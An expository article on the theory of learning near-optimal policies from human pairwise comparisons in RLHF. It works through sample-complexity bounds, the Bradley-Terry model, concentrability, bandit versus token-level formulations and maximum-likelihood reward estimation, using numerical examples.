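# Sample complexity of learning near-optimal policies from human preferences: bandit and Markov decision process guarantees

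## What does it mean to learn a near-optimal policy from comparisons?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, observes the results, and adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as possible. Ordinarily, the program receives a numerical reward after each action. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a person instead compares two pieces of behaviour and reports which is better, and the program has to work out from many such reports what to aim for and how to achieve it. Developers of large language models use RLHF after pre-training because people find it easier to compare two answers than to give one an absolute score.

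One question in the theory of RLHF is how much data it takes to learn a near-optimal policy from comparisons. A typical theorem gives a number of trials and a number of judgements after which the program's behaviour is, with high probability, close to the best possible. Most of the effort in reading such a theorem goes into understanding its definitions.

### The decision problem

An episodic Markov decision process has S states, A actions and a horizon H, the number of steps in each episode. At step h the learner observes the state s_h and takes an action a_h, and the environment then draws the next state from a distribution that depends only on s_h and a_h. Each step also has a reward r(s_h, a_h), usually between 0 and 1. The states and actions of an episode form a trajectory τ = (s_1, a_1, …, s_H, a_H) with total reward r(τ). A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random,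 and its value V(π) is the expected total reward of an episode under π. If V⋆ is the highest value any policy achieves, π is ε-optimal when V(π) ≥ V⋆ − ε.

Suppose a robot has two steps to fetch a parcel. It first turns left or right, which earns no reward. Left always leads to a storeroom. Right leads to the front desk with probability 0.8 and to a locked door with probability 0.2. The robot then either asks or searches. In the storeroom, asking earns 0.6 and searching earns 0.5. At the desk, asking earns 1 and searching earns 0. At the locked door, both earn 0. This problem has horizon H = 2, S = 4 states and A = 2 actions. "Turn left and ask" has value 0.6. "Turn right and ask" has value 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, which is the highest possible, even though one run in five on average ends at the locked door and earns nothing. Turning left and asking falls 0.2 short of this, so it is ε-optimal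 for ε = 0.2 but not for ε = 0.1.

### The comparison oracle

In RLHF the learner never sees these rewards. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, model the human judge as a comparison oracle. It takes two trajectories and returns a single bit, with

P(τ_1 beats τ_2) = σ(r(τ_1) − r(τ_2)).

The link function σ increases with the reward difference and equals one half when that difference is zero. Both trajectories must come from actual runs, because a person would struggle to judge something like a screen of random pixels.

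The usual choice of σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which gives the Bradley-Terry model. If one robot turned right, reached the desk and asked (reward 1), and another turned left and asked (reward 0.6), the judge prefers the first run with probability σ(0.4), about 0.60. If the right turn had led to the locked door instead, that probability would be σ(−0.6), about 0.35. The two cases have weights 0.8 and 0.2, so a run of the better policy beats a run of the worse one about 55 per cent of the time. Distinguishing 55 per cent from an even split by two standard errors takes 400 comparisons. Halving the gap quadruples that number, which is where the 1/ε² in many of these theorems comes from.

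Wang and colleagues prove that if the judge always picks the trajectory with the higher reward, the best policy can be impossible to identify. In the robot example, such a judge reveals only the order of the rewards 0, 0.5, 0.6 and 1. Raising the 0.6 to 0.9 preserves that order and so changes none of the judge's answers, but it makes turning left the best policy (0.9 against 0.8). Learning the size of a reward difference requires a judge whose answers sometimes disagree, because the frequency of disagreement depends on that size. The theorems therefore assume a known link function with a slope bounded away from zero, and the inverse of the smallest slope, κ, appears in the bounds.

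Comparisons rank trajectories, but the guarantee concerns policies, so a policy with higher value can still lose most comparisons. *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) compares a policy that earns 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0 with one that always earns 0.01. The first policy has ten times the value but loses nine out of ten noiseless comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry model, it wins about 52 per cent of comparisons.

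Even unlimited comparisons determine trajectory rewards only up to a constant. Adding 5 to the reward of every trajectory leaves each difference r(τ_1) − r(τ_2) unchanged, so the oracle behaves the same way. The constant does not affect which policy is best, because it raises every policy's value by the same amount. It does cause a problem for standard algorithms. Xu and colleagues point out that the learner cannot form an unbiased estimate of an action's value, which Q-learning and value iteration update. When the comparisons are between whole trajectories, rewards can also shift between steps without detection. For example, adding 0.3 to all first-step rewards and subtracting 0.3 from all second-step rewards leaves every total unchanged.

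### Two costs

Learning from comparisons requires both runs in the environment and human judgements, and a bound on the number of one may imply little about the other. Xu and colleagues count them separately because judgements are often harder to obtain, but this depends on the application. Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, consider settings such as human-robot interaction, where a run is as hard to obtain as a judgement about it.

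The number of episodes and the number of human judgements can differ widely, and either can be larger. In one version of Xu and colleagues' algorithm, the leading terms give S/ε episodes per comparison, or 40 for the robot at ε = 0.1, because many episodes never reach the state where a comparison would be useful. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2026 paper on learning under safety constraints, gives a method that uses about 1/ε⁶ trajectories but 1/ε⁸ human queries, because it has about 1/ε² evaluators judge each trajectory. At ε = 0.1, that is a million trajectories and a hundred million judgements, ignoring constant factors.

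### Two kinds of guarantee

A probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee concerns only the policy the learner outputs at the end, however badly the learner performed during learning. With probability at least 1 − δ, that policy is ε-optimal. The sample complexity is the amount of data needed to achieve this.

The regret of a learner that plays policies π_1, …, π_K in K episodes is the sum of the shortfalls V⋆ − V(π_k). When each round consists of two runs and a comparison between them, as in the work of Novoseller and colleagues, both runs count towards the regret, but the learner gets information about reward only from the difference between them.

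A regret bound can be turned into a PAC guarantee with very little work, as Jin, Bubeck and colleagues (2018) show in *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?*. Suppose every episode starts from the same state and the regret is at most C√K. Choose one of the K policies at random and hand it over. Its expected shortfall is the average one, C√K/K = C/√K. A non-negative quantity exceeds three times its mean at most a third of the time, so with probability at least two thirds the shortfall is no more than 3C/√K. Setting this equal to ε gives

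K = 9C²/ε².

With C = 10 and ε = 0.1 that is 90,000 episodes; with ε = 0.05 it is 360,000.

Jin and colleagues study ordinary reinforcement learning, with visible rewards, and write T for the number of steps, so T = KH. The better of their two algorithms has regret of order √(H³SAT), which is √(H⁴SAK) in episodes, and the conversion gives about H⁴SA/ε² episodes. They state the same expression as a number of "samples", so a sample here is an episode, and treating it as a single step would make the count wrong by a factor of H.

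The reverse conversion, from a PAC guarantee to a regret bound, gives a weaker rate. A learner with a PAC guarantee can use C/ε² episodes to find an ε-optimal policy, then play it for the rest of the K episodes. If an episode's reward never exceeds 1, the total regret is at most about C/ε² + εK, which grows as K^(2/3) under the best choice of ε. Over a million episodes, ignoring constants, that is 10,000, compared with 1,000 for a √K bound. A √K regret bound is therefore stronger than the PAC guarantee. Neither conversion bounds the number of comparisons, which needs its own analysis.

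### Upper bounds, lower bounds and what the notation hides

An upper bound says that a particular algorithm needs at most a given number of samples on every problem in a stated class. A lower bound says that, for any algorithm, some problem in the class requires at least a given number of samples. When the two bounds match, we know how many samples the class requires in the worst case.

The upper and lower bounds often do not agree. For processes with finitely many states, Xu and colleagues give an upper bound on comparisons of order H²SA/ε², up to a logarithm, and a lower bound of order SA/ε². For the robot at ε = 0.1, these expressions come to 3,200 and 800. They differ by a factor of H², which is 10,000 for a task of 100 steps. The dependence on ε is less in doubt. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) cites √T for regret and 1/ε² for samples as the traditional lower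 bounds in reinforcement learning, and compares them with faster rates for a different objective that penalises distance from a reference policy.

*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard notation used here. O(f) means at most a constant times f, Ω(f) means at least a constant times f, and Θ(f) means both. A tilde, as in Õ(f), means that logarithmic factors are dropped too. The constant might be 2 or 2,000, and the logarithms typically involve S, A, H, 1/ε and 1/δ. The figure of 3,200 therefore describes scaling and should not be used as an estimate of how many comparisons are needed.

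Authors also tend to leave out terms that matter only while data are scarce, which can hide more than leaving out constants does. The full version of the regret bound quoted above has a second term of order √(H⁹S³A³). Ignoring logarithms, this term is larger than the leading term until T reaches H⁶S²A². For episodes of 10 steps, with 100 states and 10 actions, that is 10¹² steps in total. Chen and colleagues treat such initial data requirements as a central problem of the field and write that, for a long time, the sharp guarantees held only beyond an enormous sample size.

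### Who chooses the data

In the online setting the learner decides what to try next. It has to explore, and its cost is the number of episodes and comparisons it uses. In the offline setting it receives a fixed dataset and can add nothing. For preferences, Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as N triples, each made up of two trajectories and the judge's verdict. The separate costs then collapse into the one number N. (Some papers also grant the learner a simulator that it can start from any state, which removes most of the difficulty of exploring.)

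Both settings usually need realizability, the assumption that the true reward r⋆ belongs to the class R of candidate reward functions the learner searches. The states of the robot problem fit in a small table, but nobody can tabulate every possible text, so R might instead contain linear functions of some features or neural networks of a given shape. If the robot's class contained only functions of the room it ends up in, realizability would fail, because asking and searching in the storeroom earn different rewards and no function in the class could represent that difference.

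Offline learning needs something more, because no quantity of data helps with behaviour the data never contain. A concentrability coefficient measures the mismatch. Let μ be the distribution that generated the data and π the policy the learner hopes to match, often the optimal one. Write d_h(s, a) for the probability that π is in state s and takes action a at step h, μ_h(s, a) for the same probability in the data, and d(τ) and μ(τ) for the probabilities of a whole trajectory. State-action concentrability is

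C_sa = the maximum over h, s and a of d_h(s, a) / μ_h(s, a),

and trajectory concentrability is

C_tr = the maximum over τ of d(τ) / μ(τ).

Zhan and colleagues write C_st for C_sa. Suppose the data come from a robot that flips a fair coin for both its choices, and the target is to turn right and ask. The target asks at the desk with probability 0.8, and the data-gathering robot does so with probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2, a ratio of 4. Both coefficients equal 4 here because one can tell from the room the robot is in which way it turned. If both turns led to the same room, C_sa would fall to 2, but C_tr would still be 4 because the data must contain the right turn and the asking together in one run. Over H such steps, C_sa stays at 2 and C_tr grows to 2^H, which is 1,048,576 for 20 steps. More generally, Zhan and colleagues prove that for any C of at least 1 there is a process with C_sa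 = C and C_tr = C^H. If the data-gathering robot had never turned right, both coefficients would be infinite.

### Where the question came from

The theory began with the single-step case, H = 1. In the dueling bandit that Yue and colleagues analysed in 2012, the learner repeatedly picks two options from a fixed list and learns only which one won. Christiano and colleagues brought preferences into deep reinforcement learning in 2017, using human comparisons of behaviour to train neural networks on Atari games and simulated robots. They reported experimental results but no guarantee. In 2019, Novoseller and colleagues gave what they believed to be the first regret guarantee for the multi-step problem. The guarantee was asymptotic, describing the limit of infinite data, and Xu and colleagues objected that the time needed to approach that limit could grow exponentially with H. Their 2020 paper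 gave the first finite-time bounds for general Markov decision processes. It also explained that results on dueling bandits had not simply carried over because, in a multi-step process, the judge responds to the sum of the rewards along a trajectory, and the learner cannot freely choose which states and actions contribute to that sum.

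## When is RLHF a bandit problem and when a Markov decision process?

The robot fetching a parcel has a two-step problem because it finds out which room it is in only after it has turned. A language model also acts in steps, writing an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but the result of each step is predictable because it is just the text so far plus the new token. Some researchers treat the whole answer as a single action, which gives a bandit with H = 1. Others treat every token as an action, which can put H in the thousands. Many sample complexity bounds grow with H, so this choice can change the number of comparisons in a theorem even though the task and the judge stay the same.

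### Three formulations

A contextual bandit consists of a set of prompts with a distribution over them, a set of responses, and a reward r(x, y). The learner receives a prompt x drawn from that distribution and chooses a complete response y, which ends the episode. A policy gives each prompt a distribution over responses. The judge compares two responses to the same prompt. Theorists often use this version even when they have results for the others. For example, *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2024) treats the bandit in its main text and leaves Markov decision processes to a supplement.

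*From r to Q* (2024) gives the usual definition of the token-level process, in which the state is the prompt plus all the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the text. The episode ends at an end-of-text token or at a length limit H. Compared with the bandit, this adds a state for every prefix (partial response), a known, deterministic transition function, and optionally a reward for each token. As *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out, all the randomness is then in the policy. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Any distribution over responses factorises in this way, so the two formulations allow the same policies unless further restrictions apply.

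A general Markov decision process adds transition probabilities that the learner does not know, and it allows different histories to lead to the same state. Robots need this formulation, and so do language models that talk to a user or call software tools, because the model's output does not determine the user's reply or the tool's result. *SeeUPO* (2026) treats each complete turn as one action, so a single-turn task is a contextual bandit and a multi-turn task is an ordinary Markov decision process. A conversation with ten model turns of 500 tokens each then has a horizon of H = 10, compared with H = 5,000 if each token the model generates counts as a step.

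The formulations also differ in what the learner has to explore. In the protocol of *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) for general Markov decision processes, the learner picks two policies, runs each for one episode, and receives one label comparing them. It has to learn from these episodes both how the environment behaves and what the judge prefers. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the main appeal of the bandit formulation is that the learner doesn't have to learn how the environment behaves.

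Training software mixes the two views of text generation. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), programs that estimate a value for each prefix follow the token-level view, while programs that compute one score for the response and apply it to all its tokens follow the bandit view. In both cases, the learned reward is for the whole response.

### Does the token-level view save any data?

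Breaking a response into tokens gives the learner fewer options at each step, but it increases the total number of unknowns if the learner treats every pair of prefix and next token separately. With 10 tokens and responses of length 5, there are 10⁵ = 100,000 possible responses to a prompt, each of which is one unknown for a learner that treats whole responses separately. The model can add a token to 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 = 11,111 prefixes, and each allows 10 tokens, which makes 111,110 prefix-token pairs, or 11 per cent more unknowns. Of these pairs, 100,000 belong to the last step and correspond one to one to the complete responses.

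A process with five steps, 10 actions and only 10 states at each step also has 100,000 action sequences, but only 5 × 10 × 10 = 500 state-action pairs. Many histories lead to the same state, so what the learner finds out in that state helps with all of them. In the token-level process, each prefix has exactly one history, so the learner can't reuse what it learns across histories.

These counts lead to different bounds, given here without constants and logarithms. Xu and colleagues cite a dueling bandit algorithm that needs on the order of K/ε² comparisons for K options, or 10 million for the 100,000 responses at ε = 0.1. Their multi-step bound with a simulator, of order H²SA/ε², gives about 278 million for the token-level process and 1.25 million for the process with shared states. Applying the multi-step theorem to text generation without using any further structure therefore gives a bound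 about 28 times larger than the bandit bound.

*REBEL* (2024) notes that under deterministic transitions, a state holds the same information as the sequence of actions leading to it, so the whole sequence can be treated as one arm of a bandit whose number of arms grows exponentially with the horizon. In *RL in Name Only?* (2025), Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues argue that the usual token-level process is effectively a contextual bandit. They found that GRPO, a popular reinforcement learning method, performed similarly on arithmetic and puzzle benchmarks to a simpler procedure that samples answers, checks whether they are correct, and fine-tunes the model on the results. Part of their argument depends on GRPO giving every token in an answer the same credit, but a different algorithm could use the same token-level process and assign credit unevenly.

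By contrast, Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024) prove a large advantage for the token-level formulation in *DPO Meets PPO*. In their example, the reward of a token is the logarithm of the probability that an expert model gives it, so the best response is the one with the highest probability under that model. Suppose a response has five tokens, each with 10 possible values. If the learner sees only the total reward for a response, it may have to try all 100,000 responses. Now suppose it sees the reward of every token and knows that the best response has probability at least 0.1. The learner can then discard every response that begins with a prefix whose probability is below 0.1, because adding tokens never raises the probability. At most 10 prefixes of any length can have probability 0.1 or more, and each has 10 possible next tokens, so over five positions the learner needs to try no more than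 5 × 10 × 10 = 500 responses.

(Zhong and colleagues state a smaller number, 100, but their formula leaves out the number of positions. If the best response had probability 0.9, it would give about 11 trials, yet an unlucky learner can guess wrong nine times at each of five positions.)

This saving comes from the assumption about the expert and from giving the learner five numbers per response, where the bandit learner gets one. In RLHF, the judge normally gives one bit for a pair of complete responses, so dividing a response into tokens does not provide the extra numbers.

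With one bit per pair, the learner can still save data if the class of possible rewards has structure. Suppose each token earns a fixed score that depends only on the token and its position, and a response's reward is the sum of these scores. Then 5 × 10 = 50 scores determine the rewards of all 100,000 responses, and the best response has the best token at each position. A bandit learner can use this structure as well as an MDP learner can, since the reward is a linear function with 50 coefficients. Liu and colleagues similarly assume that r(x, y) = θ·φ(x, y), where φ is a list of d features from a pretrained language model and θ is unknown. The learner then has to estimate only d numbers, regardless of how many responses exist. If the features cannot express what people want, realizability fails and the estimated reward is systematically wrong.

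Without structure of one kind or the other, exponential sample complexity is unavoidable. Zhang, Wei and Ying (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, note that if the reward can be any function of the trajectory, finding the best policy may take on the order of A^H samples. *Tokenized Bandit for LLM Decoding and Alignment* (2025) relates choosing a response token by token to searching a tree with unknown leaf values, and adds an assumption that links nodes in different branches when they represent the same token.

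Shared states can also help in analyzing PPO, the algorithm that many developers use for RLHF. Su, Liu and colleagues (2026) study its convergence in *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping*. One version of their bound contains the number of possible trajectories divided by four times the batch size. With 100,000 possible trajectories, the batch size has to exceed 25,000 before that ratio drops below 1. For processes with finitely many states at each step, they replace the trajectory count with a bound based on states, and they give a family of problems in which the amount of data needed grows only polynomially with the horizon.

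### What random transitions change

Suppose policy A always earns a total reward of 1, while policy B earns 5 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise, depending on how the environment responds. B has the higher expected reward, 1.5. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a run of B that earns 5 beats a run of A with probability σ(4), about 0.982, and a run of B that earns 0 beats it with probability σ(−1), about 0.269. Altogether B wins with probability

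0.3 × 0.982 + 0.7 × 0.269 ≈ 0.483.

So B, the better policy, loses slightly more than half of its comparisons, and collecting more of them only strengthens the evidence that B loses. This happens because the logistic function flattens out. Winning by 4 raises the probability 0.482 above one half, only about twice the 0.231 by which losing by 1 lowers it.

Whether the order reverses here depends on the size of the rewards. If we divide them all by 5, B is still the better policy and now wins about 52 per cent of comparisons, because the logistic function is nearly linear over small differences. A linear link function never reverses the order. For example, if the probability of winning were 0.5 plus 0.1 times the reward difference, B would win 55 per cent of comparisons with the original rewards.

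Xu and colleagues deal with this by assuming that whenever one policy has higher value than another, it also wins more than half the time, by a margin at least proportional to the difference in value. They prove that this holds for a linear link function. It also holds if transitions are deterministic and the judge picks the better trajectory with some fixed probability above one half. The original example with A and B violates this assumption, so their guarantee does not cover it.

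A learner can still get the right answer from Bradley-Terry comparisons if it estimates rewards before it compares policies. A run of B that earns 5 beats A's run 98.2 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 4. A run of B that earns 0 wins 26.9 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a difference of −1. The average difference is 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × (−1) = 0.5 in favour of B. The learner also has to estimate the 0.3 probability that B earns 5 from episodes, because B is better than A only if that probability is above 0.2. Separating 0.3 from 0.2 by two standard errors takes about 84 runs of B, none of which need human judgement. In a token-level process the learner would not need these runs, because it already knows what follows each action.

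The conflict between win rate and expected reward also affects algorithms used in practice. Yu (2026), in *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, analyses a method that credits actions with their win rates without fitting a reward model. In one example, a safe action earns 0 and a gamble earns 1 with probability 0.9 and loses 20 otherwise. The gamble wins nine out of ten noiseless comparisons, so the method moves towards it, although its average reward is −1.1. GRPO also chose the gamble in all 20 of Yu's simulation runs, even though it received numerical rewards. A variant that did not divide the rewards by their spread within each group chose the safe action. Zhang and colleagues avoid such reversals by having the judge compare the average quality of two batches of runs.

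Xu and colleagues prove that when transitions are random, policies may have no consistent ranking by win rate, even with a noiseless judge. For example, suppose policy X earns 2, 4 or 9, Y earns 1, 6 or 8, and Z earns 3, 5 or 7, with equal probability in each case. X beats Y in five of the nine possible pairings, Y beats Z in five, and Z beats X in five.

Deterministic transitions remove most of these difficulties, even when the policy itself is random. Suppose B is a language model that gives an answer worth 5 three times in ten and an answer worth 0 otherwise. Its win rate against A is still 48 per cent. But the learner can now find a policy that always gives the answer worth 5, which would be impossible if the environment decided whether B earned 5 or 0. If no answer is worth more, this policy has the highest expected reward and also wins at least half the time against every other policy.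 Wang and colleagues note that whenever a reward function explains the preferences and transitions are deterministic, the von Neumann winner (a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time) is the policy with the highest expected reward.

Random transitions also break an identity behind direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO uses the KL-regularised objective, which subtracts β times the divergence from a reference policy π_ref from the expected reward. For the policy π⋆ that maximises this objective in a deterministic process, Zhong and colleagues derive

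r(τ) = β Σ_h log[π⋆(a_h | s_h) / π_ref(a_h | s_h)] + V⋆(s_1),

where V⋆(s_1) is the best achievable value of the objective from the starting state. For two responses to the same prompt the last term cancels, so the policy's probabilities determine the reward difference. With random transitions, the derivation has an additional term at each step for the difference between the expected value of the next state and the value of the state that actually occurs. Suppose B makes one choice and the environment then decides the reward. The expected value is 1.5, so the additional term is 1.5 − 5 = −3.5 after a lucky run and 1.5 after an unlucky one. B took the same action in both runs, so its action probabilities are identical and cannot explain why the judge prefers the lucky one.

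### Where the number of steps enters a bound

The horizon H often appears as a factor in the bound, but part of that factor can reflect the scale of the rewards. For processes with finitely many states, Wang and colleagues give an upper bound on the number of episodes of order H³SA/ε² when each step can earn up to 1 and an episode up to H. If we rescale the rewards so that an episode earns at most 1, the bound becomes HSA/ε².

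The scale also affects κ, one divided by the smallest slope of the link function. For Bradley-Terry preferences over totals between 0 and H, κ is about 5 when H = 1, 150 when H = 5, and 22,000 when H = 10. This growth comes from the range of the total, so if the reward of a complete response lies between 0 and 1, κ is about 5 however many tokens the response has.

The bound for one algorithm by Wang and colleagues is the sum of a term for learning the reward and a term for learning the transitions. The transition term is proportional to the logarithm of the number of candidate transition models, so it is zero when there is only one candidate, as in text generation.

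The token-level process is again equivalent to the bandit in terms of coverage. The last prefix and the last token together make up the whole response, so state-action concentrability is at least as large as trajectory concentrability. It cannot be larger, because the ratio for a prefix is an average of the ratios for its completions, so the two are equal. They can differ only when different histories share a state.

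Finally, a policy can be Markov or history-dependent. A Markov policy depends only on the current state and the step number, which is enough when the total reward is a sum over steps. If a judge dislikes a robot that enters the same room twice, the policy may need to depend on the whole history. In the process with 10 states at each of five steps, a deterministic Markov policy specifies 50 actions, one per state and step, while a history-dependent one specifies about a billion. Many bounds grow with the logarithm of the number of policies, which is about 115 for Markov policies and 2.3 billion for history-dependent ones. A language model's state already contains the full text, so the two classes are the same for it.

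| Where the steps enter | Contextual bandit | Token-level process | General Markov decision process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | H = 1, so no factor | Factors of H appear in multi-step theorems; treating the response as one action removes them | Factors of H, some of them due to the scale of the rewards |
| Transition learning | None | None, because the transitions are known | Extra episodes, and sometimes a separate term in the bound |
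| Coverage | Ratio of response probabilities | C_sa = C_tr, the same ratio as in the bandit | C_sa can stay at C while C_tr reaches C^H |
| Reward range | Range of the response's reward | Same range if the judge's reward for the response is the same | Up to H if each step earns up to 1, with κ growing roughly as e^H |
| Policy class | Prompt to response | Prefix to next token; Markov and history-dependent policies coincide | Markov policies suffice for rewards that add up over steps; other rewards may need the history |

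## How many comparisons does it take to learn the reward?

A learner that knows the link function can turn a win rate into a reward difference. In practice, though, it usually gets only one answer per pair, so it has to estimate the reward from single answers about many pairs. The usual method is maximum likelihood, which picks the reward function that makes the judge's answers most probable. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) bounds the error of this estimate for a linear reward.

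### The bound for a linear reward

Let the reward again be linear, r(x, y) = θ⋆·φ(x, y), with d known features φ and d unknown coefficients θ⋆. For comparison i, let z_i be the features of the first response minus those of the second, and let o_i be 1 if the judge prefers the first and 0 otherwise. Under the Bradley-Terry model, o_i equals 1 with probability σ(θ⋆·z_i).

Maximum likelihood minimises the logistic loss

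ℓ(θ) = −(1/n) Σ_i [o_i log σ(θ·z_i) + (1 − o_i) log σ(−θ·z_i)].

If θ predicts a win with probability 0.9, a win adds 0.11 to the sum and a loss adds 2.30. The gradient of the loss is

−(1/n) Σ_i (o_i − σ(θ·z_i)) z_i.

At the true θ⋆, each term o_i − σ(θ⋆·z_i) has mean zero, so the gradient there contains only the judge's noise. Call it g.

The curvature of the loss (its matrix of second derivatives) is (1/n) Σ_i σ′(θ·z_i) z_i z_iᵀ. The slope σ′ is never below 1/κ, so the curvature is at least Σ_D/κ, where

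Σ_D = (1/n) Σ_i z_i z_iᵀ

depends only on which pairs the judge saw. Write Δ for the error θ̂ − θ⋆ of the estimate θ̂ and measure its size by

‖Δ‖_D = √(ΔᵀΣ_DΔ) = √((1/n) Σ_i (Δ·z_i)²).

This is the root-mean-square error in the estimated reward differences, taken over the pairs in the data.

The bound now takes three steps.

1. The estimate minimises the loss, so ℓ(θ̂) ≤ ℓ(θ⋆). Because of the curvature, ℓ(θ̂) is also at least ℓ(θ⋆) + g·Δ + ‖Δ‖²_D/(2κ). Together these give ‖Δ‖²_D/(2κ) ≤ −g·Δ.
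2. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, −g·Δ is at most √(gᵀΣ_D⁻¹g) times ‖Δ‖_D. Dividing by ‖Δ‖_D gives ‖Δ‖_D ≤ 2κ√(gᵀΣ_D⁻¹g).
3. Each answer o_i has variance at most 1/4, so the expected value of gᵀΣ_D⁻¹g is at most d/(4n).

The typical error is therefore at most about κ√(d/n). Zhu and colleagues state a version that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

‖Δ‖_(Σ_D+λI) ≤ C √(κ²(d + log(1/δ))/n + λB²).

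Here C is an unspecified constant and B bounds the length of θ. The small number λ keeps the formula usable when Σ_D has no inverse.

Suppose there are 10 features and no two responses differ in reward by more than 1, which makes κ about 5.1. If C = 1 and we ignore δ and λ, an error of 0.1 requires κ²d/0.1², or about 26,000 comparisons. Lowering δ from 5 per cent to 0.1 per cent requires only 30 per cent more data, because it raises d + log(1/δ) from 13.0 to 16.9.

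Annotators often rank several responses at once. To train InstructGPT, OpenAI split each ranking of K responses into K(K − 1)/2 pairs, or 36 pairs for nine responses. Zhu and colleagues prove that treating these pairs as separate comparisons still gives a convergent estimate, but n in their bound counts rankings, so having more pairs per ranking does not tighten it. Fitting the probability of the whole ranking instead gives an estimate with lower asymptotic variance. In their simulations with three features and up to 500 rankings, this method also had the smaller error, and its advantage was larger for rankings of nine responses than for rankings of four.

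### Errors the data cannot reveal

A small ‖Δ‖_D guarantees accuracy only on pairs like those people compared. Suppose the two features are accuracy and politeness. In 99 of every 100 comparisons the responses differ by one unit of accuracy only, and in the remaining one they differ by one unit of politeness only. An overall error of 0.1 then allows the accuracy coefficient to be off by about 0.1 but the politeness coefficient to be off by 1.0, because politeness contributes only a hundredth of the average. If no pair differs in politeness, every value of that coefficient gives the same loss, and more data of the same kind will not help. For a new pair with feature difference v, the error in the estimated reward difference is at most

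‖Δ‖_D √(vᵀΣ_D⁻¹v),

and the second factor is 1.0 for accuracy and 10 for politeness.

The judge does not have to compare every pair. Consider a single prompt where each response has its own unknown reward, and a graph with a line between any two responses the judge compared. Zhu and colleagues note that their bound works without λ when this graph is connected. For example, comparing A with B and B with C is enough to estimate how much better A is than C, but if the judge compares only A with B and C with D, the gap between the two pairs remains unknown.

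Some of these gaps are harmless. In an example by Zhu and colleagues, two actions have features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Their difference is (0, 1), so comparing them gives no information about the first coefficient, but that coefficient adds the same amount to both rewards and cannot affect the choice between them. If the estimated politeness coefficient is too high, however, a policy trained to maximise the estimated reward may favour very polite responses. Pessimism guards against this by ranking policies on the least favourable reward consistent with the data.

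### Larger classes of reward functions

A similar guarantee holds without linearity. Suppose the learner searches a finite class of |R| candidate rewards that contains the true one. Take a wrong candidate whose predicted win probabilities have root-mean-square error e. After n independent comparisons, this candidate fits the data at least as well as the truth with probability at most exp(−ne²/4). Adding up this probability over all candidates and setting the total to δ shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the maximum-likelihood estimate satisfies

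e² ≤ 4 log(|R|/δ)/n.

A lemma in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) implies the same bound, and it also holds when the learner chooses its comparisons as it goes. With δ = 0.05 and a target error of 0.05 in probability, n is about 27,000 for a million candidates and about 38,000 for a billion.

The size of an infinite class can be measured by its covering number at scale ε, the smallest number of functions such that every member of the class lies within ε of one of them. For linear rewards with coefficient and feature vectors of length at most 1, this number is at most (1 + 2/ε)^d. With d = 10 and ε = 0.01, its logarithm is at most about 53, so the bound again grows in proportion to d, with an extra logarithmic factor. Many likelihood proofs use a bracketing number, which counts pairs of nearby lower and upper functions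 such that every candidate's predicted probabilities lie between some pair. The upper function then bounds the likelihood of every candidate in its bracket. A covering number may not suffice for these proofs because a small change to a probability near zero can change its logarithm greatly. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* gives a bound of this general form directly for rewards, in which the squared errors in reward differences, summed over all comparisons so far, stay below a multiple of the logarithm of the class size.

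The error e above is an error in probability and does not involve κ, but converting it to an error in reward can multiply it by κ. If rewards differ by at most 1, an error of 0.05 in probability becomes an error of at most 0.25 in reward. If they can differ by as much as 10, the same calculation gives a bound of about 1,100, which is uninformative because it is far larger than the range of the rewards.

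### What κ is for different reward ranges

The slope of the logistic function at a reward difference u is σ(u)(1 − σ(u)). Its inverse, as *Learning What to Recommend* (2026) also writes it, is

1/σ′(u) = 2 + e^u + e^(−u).

The slope is smallest where the difference is largest, so κ is the value of this expression at that point. The last column below repeats the earlier calculation, κ²d/0.1² with d = 10.

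| Largest reward difference | Best response beats worst | κ | κ² | Comparisons in the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the limit of equal rewards) | 50% | 4 | 16 | 16,000 |
| 1 | 73% | 5.1 | 26 | 26,000 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 150 | 22,600 | 23 million |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,000 | 485 million | 485 billion |

In the Bradley-Terry model, a reward difference of 1 always means a 73 per cent win rate. Dividing all the rewards by 10 therefore does not remove the problem, because the smaller rewards would describe a less decisive judge. So κ is large whenever people agree almost unanimously about some pairs, as they might when one answer is correct and the other is nonsense.

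Papers also define the range differently. In *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (2026), κ is about e^(2S), which matches rewards that lie between −S and S and so can differ by 2S. At S = 5, κ is more than 22,000. Zhu and colleagues limit the length of a feature vector to L. They use LB as the largest reward difference in their pairwise bound and 2LB in one of their ranking bounds. Two feature vectors of length L can differ by 2L, so 2LB is the safe choice.

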